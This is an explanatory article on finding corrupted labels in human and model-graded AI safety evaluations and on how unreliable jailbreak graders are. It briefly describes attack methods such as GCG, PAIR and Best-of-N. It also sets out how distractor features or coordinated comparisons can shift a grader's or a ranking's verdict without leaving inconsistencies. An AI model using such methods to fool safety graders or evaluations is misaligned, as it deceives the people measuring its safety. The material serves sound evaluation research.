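# Detecting corrupted labels in human and model-graded safety evaluation data

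## Safety labels, pairwise comparisons and the ways labels go wrong

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model produces harmful output, or which of several models does so least often. An evaluator sends the model a prompt, and a rater (a person) or a model grader (a language model or trained classifier) judges the response. These judgements are called labels, and the safety figures that developers publish are largely counts and averages of them. If enough labels are wrong, or if the errors fall on the few labels that most affect the result, a model can look safer than its rival when it isn't.

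A label is corrupted if it does not come from an honest, competent application of the labelling question. The cause can be carelessness, bias or sabotage. Differing from what most raters chose does not by itself make a label corrupted, which is a large part of why corrupted labels are hard to find. Most of the mathematics for finding them is older than language models. Statisticians have long worked on recovering a ranking from pairwise comparisons when some of the results are wrong, and their methods also apply to comparisons between responses.

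### Yes/no labels and the rates computed from them

The simplest record in a safety dataset holds a prompt, a response and one label, safe or unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, that provide such labels without detailed guidelines for choosing between safe and unsafe. When one label covers both the prompt and the response, a rater may mark a polite refusal unsafe because the prompt was vile, even though the instructions asked only about the response.

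Developers use the same format at scale. For GPT-5, OpenAI had language models grade each completion on a metric called "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", based on whether the model's response and actions are disallowed under the company's policies. The card also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards. Some evaluations use a short scale instead of a yes/no label. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers rated each response from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe).

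In red teaming, where testers deliberately try to draw out harmful content, the headline figure is the attack success rate: the share of attempts that a grader marks as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what the grader's mistakes do to it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attacks that truly succeed. Let TPR be the share of true successes that the grader marks as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then, on average,

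$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the grader catches 90% of the real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal reported rates, because missed successes lower the rate and wrongly flagged failures raise it.

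Two success rates can also differ enormously when every label is correct, because testers define an attempt differently. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if each response to a harmful prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, a tester who samples 392 responses and counts any single harmful one as a success will succeed on that prompt with probability 0.98.

A grader's TPR, also called recall, is the share of truly positive items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, which is 0.75 and 0.83 for the two systems above. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) applies both measures to sorting responses into benign ones and jailbreaks (cases where the attack got past the model's safety training). They apply equally well to a method that detects corrupted labels. Suppose 50 labels in 1,000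 are corrupted and the method flags 80, of which 40 are among the 50. Recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.5, so the method has found most of the corrupted labels but has also flagged 40 correct ones. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a method that flags nothing is still right about 95% of the labels.

### Why evaluators ask for comparisons

The alternative to a yes/no label is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses and picks the safer, better or more harmful one, and sometimes says by how much. The best-known public source of such data is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), where visitors vote between models' answers. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes.

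Raters can compare two responses without agreeing on where "unsafe" begins. A strict rater and a lenient one may label the same response differently and still agree about which of two responses is worse. There is some evidence that comparisons are also less noisy. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports 4.5 times less noise in pairwise judgements of closely matched items than in absolute scores. Even so, the pairwise judgements were right only 55.1% of the time when the items were one quality step apart, and no more than 64.4% of the time at any larger gap.

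However, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found comparisons easier to manipulate. Distractor features, which are irrelevant traits that a model grader is biased toward, flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. The two results are compatible because a format can reduce random noise and still give more weight to superficial differences between responses. Someone who knows the grader's biases can introduce those differences deliberately.

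The wording of the question matters at least as much as the format. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the responses for harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, had failing harmlessness scores (−1 or lower) in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was second from the bottom in preference. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank them by danger. They do show that, even for experts, "which answer is better?" is a different question from "which answer is safer?" If a preference is read as a safety label, an honest answer can look corrupted. Elhassan and colleagues treat such answers as if they were corrupted in their adjusted ranking, where they flip the preference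 and refit whenever a clinician preferred one response but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy.

### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons form a comparison graph, with a point for each item and a line, or edge, between each compared pair. The items may be individual responses or whole models. Each item has a hidden score, which the comparisons are used to estimate. The graph has to be connected because, if it splits into separate pieces, the data can't relate the scores in one piece to those in another.

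The usual link between scores and outcomes is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952; Fang, Han and colleagues survey its theory in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Each item $i$ has a positive score $w_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

An item with score 3 therefore beats an item with score 1 with probability 3/(3+1) = 0.75. Scores of 30 and 10 give the same probability because only the ratio matters, so analysts must fix the scale by convention. Logarithms are often easier to work with. Writing $u_i = \log w_i$ turns the rule into $P(i \text{ beats } j) = 1/(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)})$, which depends only on the difference between the two log scores.

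The Bradley-Terry model is useful for finding wrong labels because it has so few free parameters. Thirteen items make 78 pairs, and without a model each pair could have any win probability. Bradley-Terry determines all 78 probabilities from 12 numbers, so some comparisons can contradict others. However, no set of scores can represent a real rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

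Maximum likelihood fitting picks the scores that make the observed outcomes most probable. If A beat B in three comparisons out of four, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, where $p$ is A's chance of winning. This probability peaks at $p = 0.75$, so A's score is three times B's. Flipping one of A's wins makes the two scores equal. With many items, a computer maximises the sum of the log probabilities, and at the maximum each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

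A finite maximum does not always exist. If an item wins every comparison, raising its log score always improves the fit, so the score has no finite best value. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. One corrupted label can therefore determine whether an item has a finite score. A common remedy is to penalize large scores.

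Comparisons that come with a size allow a different fit, least squares on score differences. If $y_{ij}$ is the reported margin of $i$ over $j$, one chooses scores $s$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \bigl(y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs. Repeated yes/no comparisons can be put in this form by taking the logarithm of wins over losses as the margin, as long as neither count is zero. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) describes the geometry: the fit splits the data into a part that some set of scores explains exactly and a remainder made of loops that do not add up.

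Suppose raters compare three items and put A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 5. The first two margins imply that A leads C by 2, so the three margins are inconsistent by 3. The least-squares scores are 2, 0 and −2, which imply margins of 2, 2 and 4, so each comparison misses by 1. If the 5 was the corrupted entry, the fit has spread its error evenly across all three comparisons, and nothing in the triangle shows which one is wrong. Identifying it takes further comparisons, so that the corrupted comparison is part of several inconsistent loops and the correct ones are not.

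Squaring the errors also lets a comparison's influence on the fitted scores grow in proportion to its error, without limit. Under the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the influence of one yes/no outcome is bounded, because it is proportional to the gap between the outcome (0 or 1) and its predicted probability, which can't exceed 1.

### What the standard theory takes for granted

Proofs that these methods recover the right scores must assume something about which pairs get compared, usually that every pair has the same chance $p$ of being compared, independently of every other pair. The comparisons then form an Erdős-Rényi random graph. For $n$ items, the graph is likely to be connected only if $p$ is at least around $\ln(n)/n$. With 100 items this threshold is about 4.6%, and at half that density about ten items are never compared.

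Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, rank $n$ items by counting wins over $r$ rounds, in each of which every pair is compared with probability $p$. Call an item's strength its chance of beating a randomly chosen item. Counting wins almost always finds the top $k$ items if the $k$-th item's strength exceeds the next one's by at least $8\sqrt{\log n/(npr)}$. No method is reliable if the gap can be as small as $\frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\log n/(npr)}$. The result doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model, but it does require random pairing, because win counts are a fair measure only if every item faces, on average, the same mix of opponents.

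Real comparison graphs are rarely so even. Fang and colleagues point out that the Erdős-Rényi model doesn't capture clusters well, or items with far more comparisons than others. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) covers a wider class of graphs by adding an imaginary adversary to the design. The adversary is a way to describe the worst case and need not be an attacker.

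The other standard assumption is that the noise in each outcome is independent of the rest, given the true scores and the choice of pairs. For yes/no labels, the equivalent assumption is that raters' errors are independent given the true label, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Majority voting relies on this independence. If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three make mistakes on the same items, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the second and third raters add no accuracy even though their agreement makes the labels look more reliable.

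### Five reasons a label can look wrong

Suppose a dataset labels a response about combining two medicines as safe, but a careful second reading would find it unsafe. The label may be chance noise, a slip that the same rater would not repeat tomorrow. The rater may have carelessly clicked through the whole batch without reading it. Human raters and model graders may share a bias toward fluent, confident responses, so that nearly all of them would label this one safe. Someone with a stake in the result may have deliberately entered the wrong label or written the response to please the grader. Or the rater may have read the response properly, understood the question, and sincerely believe that adults should have this information.

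That last case is disagreement, not corruption, and it is common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. A method that deleted every minority vote in these datasets would mostly delete opinions. Both contain general preference data, so the proportions may differ for safety labels. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control where raters misunderstood the task, a clearer policy where its wording was ambiguous, and deliberation where raters hold different values.

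How far can statistics separate the five? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a useful piece of bookkeeping. They write the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the truth, $\beta_j$ an error that comes from the item itself, $\rho_i$ the rater's stable tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ momentary noise. Asking the same rater about the same item twice exposes $\sigma$. Having each rater label many items that others also label exposes $\rho$, at least relative to the other raters, so someone who is consistently careless or lenient will stand out. (In a pairwise comparison a constant leniency cancels, because the same person judges both sides.)

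Labels alone cannot separate shared bias from the truth, because the truth $\mu_j$ and the shared error $\beta_j$ enter only as a sum. If one rose by a point and the other fell by a point, every label in the dataset would stay the same. Adding more raters with the same bias cannot help. Separating the two requires outside information, such as a trusted sample of carefully relabelled items, or an assumption about which raters are free of the bias.

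Honest disagreement sometimes forms a pattern in the labels, because people who share a background or values tend to differ from the majority in the same direction. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings. But the standard models of rater competence treat the consensus as correct, so *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that they risk discarding a minority group's valid labels. It proposes a model that estimates competence while keeping differences between groups. Even then, statistical analysis can identify a group of raters who label alike but cannot show whether they do so because they share a conviction or because they share an employer.

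Manipulation leaves no distinctive pattern, since random vandalism looks like carelessness and a coordinated campaign looks like a minority view. A well-informed attacker can even avoid creating any inconsistency. Suppose the true margins between the three items discussed earlier are A over B by 1, B over C by 1, and A over C by 2. An attacker who controls both of C's comparisons shifts each by 3 in C's favour, so that C leads B by 2 and A by 1. The margins are still consistent with one another, so least squares fits them with no error, but C has moved from last place to first. The same method works for any group of items if the attacker controls all the comparisons between that group and the rest.

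## Errors in human safety labels and how a second reading finds them

Reading C's response could expose the attacker in the last example, but no calculation on the margins can. Checking a label against the text it describes is the most direct way to find an error, but safety datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of items, so the hard part is choosing which ones a person should reread.

### How raters go wrong

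Some raters barely read what they label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several, researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers. They still had to pay everyone, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. This wasn't a safety task, but safety raters can be just as tempted to rush. Some visitors to public leaderboards also vote without caring about the answer. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) reports that if 10% of votes are poor, whether from apathy or malice, a model's rank can change by up to five places.

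Other raters read carefully but apply the wrong rule, often because the guidelines left it unclear. In one BeaverTails exchange, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do it. The exchange is labelled "unsafe", which makes sense only if the rater was judging the question. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models argue over whether a response breaks a written policy. Most of the system's disagreements with BeaverTails labels came from differences in how harm was defined and which piece of text the label covered. In the same tests, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 matched 94% of the labels in the XSTest benchmark but only half of those in BeaverTails. A gap that wide probably reflects different labelling rules at least as much as careless raters.

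Surface cues can also mislead raters. One comment in Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites, insults nobody but is labelled toxic, apparently because it calls an analogy "silly and flawed". Polished writing can make a faulty response look good. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports invented citations and wrong dates in responses that raters had given the top mark for helpfulness, and suggests that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text.

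### Raters who hand the work to a language model

A rater can also paste the item into a chatbot and copy down its verdict. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasting and tab-switching. They suspected language-model help with at least one written answer from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research, and from over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases.

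*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) observed AI use directly by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, or lower, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly.

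One per cent is probably low enough for most research, but the details are more worrying for anyone collecting safety labels. More than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the format of a safety label, and Prolific's detector screens only open-ended text. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions had plainly prohibited AI.

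The usual signs that a crowd worker used a language model are also of limited use for safety labels. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect free text from crowd workers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Among the 44 who had noticed language-model answers, the two most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. A click on "unsafe" has no writing style to check, which leaves timing and browser behaviour, and these are available only if they were recorded during labelling.

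The habit is also concentrated in a few workers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. If a dataset takes thousands of labels from each of a few people, one such worker could affect a large share of it. Removing a few workers would also remove most of the assisted submissions, provided someone can identify them.

### Predicting a label from similar examples

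Wrong labels can be found by predicting each item's label from its text, using either a model or a set of similar examples. Items whose recorded labels differ strongly from the predictions are flagged for a person to review.

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the first two steps to 11 safety datasets. It dates from 2023–24, before people routinely used large language models as the second reader, and uses a simple predictor. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and the labels of an item's nearest neighbours serve as the prediction. If eight of ten neighbours are labelled "safe" and two "unsafe", a recorded label of "safe" scores 0.97 for agreement and "unsafe" scores 0.24. The items with the lowest scores are treated as suspected label errors.

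How many suspects to flag depends on how noisy the labels are. Zhu and colleagues describe the noise with a label transition matrix, whose entries are

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded label is } j \mid \text{true label is } i).$$

With perfect labels, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0. For safe/unsafe labels, only two numbers matter: $a$, the share of truly safe items that raters record as unsafe, and $b$, the share of truly unsafe items that they record as safe.

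Estimating $a$ and $b$ without knowing any true labels looks impossible, and it does take a strong assumption: that an item and its two nearest neighbours share the same true label. Let $p$ be the share of items that are truly unsafe. If errors on neighbouring items are also independent, then

$$P(\text{one recorded unsafe}) = p(1-b) + (1-p)a,$$
$$P(\text{two neighbours both recorded unsafe}) = p(1-b)^2 + (1-p)a^2,$$
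$$P(\text{all three recorded unsafe}) = p(1-b)^3 + (1-p)a^3.$$

The left-hand sides are frequencies that anyone can count. Suppose half the items are truly unsafe, raters miss a fifth of those, and they wrongly mark a tenth of the safe ones. The three frequencies are then 45%, 32.5% and 25.65%, and solving the equations backwards recovers the three unknowns. (There is a second solution with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped, which one rules out by assuming that raters do better than chance.)

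Applying Bayes' rule to the matrix gives the number of labels to flag. With the BeaverTails estimates of $a = 0.154$ and $b = 0.111$, and half the items truly unsafe as before, about 52% of labels would be "unsafe", and 14.8% of those would be wrong. The method would flag the 14.8% of "unsafe" labels that agree least with their neighbours. It would flag "safe" labels in the same way, using the share of those that are wrong.

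The results in the table are percentages. The first seven rows are separate labels on the Civil Comments data, which the company Jigsaw released. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF come from Peking University, and Harmless and Red-Team come from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Labels flagged and changed | Harmless recorded as harmful (estimate) | Harmful recorded as harmless (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.82 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
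| Severe toxicity | 5.40 | 26.5 | 35.7 |
| Obscene | 2.22 | 36.9 | 27.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 2.35 | 34.1 | 12.7 |
| Identity attack | 5.74 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Insult | 4.39 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Threat | 3.95 | 32.9 | 18.4 |
| BeaverTails | 6.96 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Harmless | 15.11 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Red-Team | 12.36 | 17.4 | 18.7 |

The 6.16% average in the first column is the share of safety data that the algorithm flagged. People checked very few of the flags, so the actual error rate could be different.

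The columns also don't agree well with each other. The BeaverTails estimates imply that somewhere between 11.1% and 15.4% of its labels are wrong, roughly twice the share flagged. Zhu and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that their cleaning is cautious. The mismatch is worse for toxicity. If raters marked 29.7% of harmless comments as toxic, at least 29.7% of all comments would have that label, but the paper reports about 14%. The matrices are better read as a rough index of noise than as literal error rates.

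The two highest flag rates partly reflect how the researchers rebuilt the data, which could produce wrong labels even when raters made no mistakes. Anthropic's Harmless dataset records which of two conversations is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the less harmful one "harmless", even when both were very harmful. The resulting labels carry almost no information, as the 50/50 estimates show. They also cut Red-Team's long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, so an innocuous opening line in a harmful conversation was labelled "harmful".

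### How many of the flags are right

In-house raters checked the toxicity labels by rereading 1,000 comments flagged as possible label errors and 1,000 unflagged ones. They judged the original label wrong for 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones, so the flags had a precision of 41.5%.

Zhu and colleagues also report a "hit rate" of 68.71%, because 415 of the 604 errors in their sample were in the flagged group. The method's recall on the full dataset is only about 10%, because flagged comments made up half of the sample but make up only 4.82% of the data. In 100,000 comments, about 2,000 of the 4,820 flagged comments would have wrong labels, as would about 18,000 of the 95,180 unflagged comments.

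That calculation assumes the in-house raters are right, which they may not always be. Civil Comments has several raters per comment, and Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of them thought it was. A new rater with a different threshold will count many labels as errors, including some that nobody got wrong. So the 18.9% error rate among unflagged comments could be mostly mistakes or mostly disagreement, and the check doesn't show which.

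Either way, it's a bad idea to skip the third step and let the algorithm correct the labels itself. Before cleaning, 97 of the 1,000 flagged comments were labelled toxic. After cleaning, 903 were, but the in-house raters considered only 366 toxic. By their judgement, the automatic corrections fixed 415 labels and made 585 correct labels wrong.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that classifiers trained on the corrected labels did better, even on the human-checked comments, where one model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 47.33 to 53.89. Both results can be true because nine in ten corrections added a toxic label, and a classifier trained on more toxic examples may catch more toxic comments, even if many of those examples are doubtful. Doubtful labels matter more in evaluation data, where they are counted directly.

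The flags are still useful for deciding what to read first. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they save about 90% of the human effort of finding toxic comments that raters missed, but this assumes that such comments make up only 3% of the data. Judging by the control sample, someone reading flagged comments finds errors of all kinds about 2.2 times as fast as someone reading unflagged ones, which saves a little over half the effort.

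### Language models as the second reader

A language model that reads the item can replace the vote among neighbours. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four models with four prompts each and averaged the label probabilities from all 16 combinations to get the ensemble's prediction. If the ensemble gives "consistent" a probability of 0.97 and the dataset label is "inconsistent", they flag the item with confidence 0.97.

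None of their datasets concerns safety. Four contain labels for whether a text is factually consistent with its source, in summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, and a fifth contains ratings of summary quality. In a sample of 160 items from each of the first four, two experts reread every item whose label was disputed, without seeing the original label or the models' answer. They found error rates of 21.2% for dialogue, 16.9% for summaries, 8.1% for fact-checking and 6.2% for paraphrases. Allowing for the small samples, the lower bounds on these rates range from 3.0% to 15.8%.

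The flags were much more useful when the models were confident. Experts sided with the models in a little under half of all disagreements, but where the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. An evaluator who can pay for 100 rereadings should therefore start with the disagreements where the models are most confident, because disagreement alone is weak evidence that the human label is wrong.

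Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of the nine models tested. GPT-4 rose from third to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller classifier, fell from second to eighth. Some of this change comes from the procedure, because the experts reviewed only items where the ensemble disagreed with the label. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the answer of an ensemble that included GPT-4. The experts could correct errors that favoured DeBERTa-v3 over the ensemble, but they never reviewed errors that favoured the ensemble.

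The two-thirds figure may not carry over to safety labels. Whether a summary contradicts its source usually has a definite answer, but whether a comment is toxic depends on where one draws the line. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model labelled 1.25 million Civil Comments. It marked 22.3% of them toxic, including 65.1% of those that human labellers had marked toxic and 18.8% of the rest. Those rates imply that it disagreed with the human label on about one comment in five, or some 250,000 comments. These disagreements don't by themselves show that the human labels are wrong, since the model probably has a lower threshold for "toxic".

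Song and colleagues, at Google, avoid some of this by asking whether labels fit with one another. Their method works on pairwise comparisons, including the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. A language model first estimates the probability that raters preferred the response they did. It then does so again after seeing a similar comparison with its recorded answer. The shift is

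$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x$ is a pair of responses, $y$ the recorded preference, $i$ the item under test and $j$ its neighbour. A strongly negative shift means that the neighbour's label makes this one less plausible. The method averages over 15 neighbours, flags the extreme values in both directions, and shows each flagged item to a second model along with the neighbour that contradicts it most.

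On this data, the second model confirmed errors among flagged items 2.2 times as often as among random ones. It confirmed 191 errors in the test set, which evaluators use to score other models. At least two of three such models agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on 38. The count therefore rests only on models' judgments and varies fivefold depending on how much agreement is required.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed only moderately until they discussed their disagreements. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a recheck of 100 research-paper annotations that had already passed human quality control found that 26 were wrong, often because the annotators had overlooked small details. Five reviewers reread all of *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made of records of AI agents at work. They changed few of the safe/unsafe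 labels but made 165 corrections to the more detailed ones, such as the cause of the risk. Errors in the detailed labels may be acceptable to an evaluator who needs only a safe/unsafe rate.

### Errors that look like the rule

All of these methods look for labels that don't fit the pattern in the data, so they miss errors common enough to form the pattern. Suppose a dataset contains 100 polite refusals of vile requests, and raters marked 90 of them unsafe because of the request. Most neighbours of any refusal are then labelled "unsafe", so a method that compares neighbours predicts "unsafe", accepts the 90 wrong labels and flags the ten correct ones. A classifier trained on the same labels would learn the raters' mistake and do the same. In the equations above, an error shared by whole neighbourhoods raises $p$ rather than $a$, which makes the responses appear more dangerous than they are.

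High agreement between raters offers no protection. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is good at exposing carelessness. Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers agreed 60.5% of the time, which sounds tolerable, but a version of kappa for several raters came to 0.07, barely better than chance.

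Two raters who make the same mistake can agree almost perfectly even when about 30% of their labels are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are truly unsafe and another 300 are polite refusals that both raters consider unsafe. Each rater marks 400 responses unsafe, and they differ on only 40. Observed agreement is 0.96 and chance agreement is 0.52, which gives a kappa of 0.92, almost perfect by the usual conventions.

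Michael Hardy's *All that Glitters* (2024) documents the problem in expert ratings of classroom teaching, which were very unreliable even though they served as the "gold" standard. On standard measures, some language models appeared to rate better than humans. Stricter measures showed that this success came partly from spurious correlations, and that both models and humans had racial biases. Hardy also estimated that human raters would become less reliable if they were influenced by GPT models' ratings. This is a good reason to hide the model's answer from whoever reviews a flag, as Nahum and colleagues did.

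A reviewing model that wasn't trained on the dataset's labels may still be influenced by the same fluent prose or alarming words as the raters, and models tend to share mistakes. The problem is worse when raters consult a chatbot. If a rater copied ChatGPT's answer and a similar model does the second reading, the two will tend to agree, and the label will look unusually trustworthy.

The only way to learn what the flags miss is to have people also read some of the unflagged items. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports such a reading of conversations that a language model had labelled and a second check had passed. The readers found four toxic threads marked as non-toxic. Three were quarrels over tone around a request that someone had closed without resolving it.

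## Errors made by model graders

The GitHub readers checked a model's labels by hand. Many safety evaluations omit this check, so their published figures include the grader's mistakes.

Some graders are classifiers, and others are general chat models with a prompt that describes what to look for. The wording of that prompt can matter as much as the model. For this reason, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which audits 37 models with five types of prompt, treats each combination of model and prompt as a separate grader.

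### Four graders, four success rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The graders were HarmBench's own classifier and three small chat models. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated their majority vote as the correct label.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Success rate it would report |
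|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

The last column follows from precision and recall. If a share $\alpha$ of the responses is truly harmful, then

$$\text{share flagged} = \alpha \cdot \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}},$$

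and Gao's figures imply that $\alpha$ is about 45%. From identical responses, an evaluator using the classifier would report that 53% of the attacks succeeded, and one using the smallest chat model would report 3%.

A grader can have high precision and still miss most harmful responses. When Qwen2.5-7B flagged a response as harmful, it was right 94% of the time, but it missed about five in six harmful responses. Accuracy isn't a much better guide, since the smallest model scored 57% and labeling every response harmless would have scored 55%.

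The three chat models are weak by current standards, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so the prompt wording may explain some of the harm they missed. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench provides this set of responses for validating it.

### The same classifier on harder responses

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three other graders on responses to deliberate attacks, and found that the graders did little better than guessing. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and sent them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B.

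They used five attacks. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, here many times. GCG uses an automated search to find a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to start by agreeing. GCG-REINFORCE runs the same search but guides it with a grader's verdicts. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the request's characters and keeps the answer a grader rates most harmful.

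People then labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of them, and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. The labels measure compliance, so malicious code that would never run still counts as harmful if the model complied with the request.

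The other three graders were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, all specialised safety models. For the main test, Schwinn and colleagues reduced the data to 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. Many of the results were close to 50%. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

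A badly placed threshold doesn't explain these results, because JailJudge also did poorly on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect grader has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

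### What the near-chance result covers

The same classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test and about half the time in Schwinn and colleagues' test. Schwinn and colleagues argue that graders fail on text unlike the examples their developers checked them on. Attacks can distort the output, each model writes in its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to recognise. Accuracy did vary with the attack, the model and the type of harm, but some of the drop, possibly most of it, comes from how the team chose which responses to label.

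A fifth model grader, StrongREJECT, scored every response first, and people labelled only the 6,642 it flagged. They judged 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages.) StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the test, and similar models may well make the same mistakes. The test leaves out the plain refusals that graders usually get right and the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. The near-chance figures therefore apply only to responses StrongREJECT flagged, and don't measure the graders' recall on ordinary output.

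Schwinn and colleagues used the filter because nearly all of Best-of-N's thousands of attempts fail, and labelling the refusals would have exhausted the budget. Labelling a small random sample of the unflagged responses would still have helped to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the filter.

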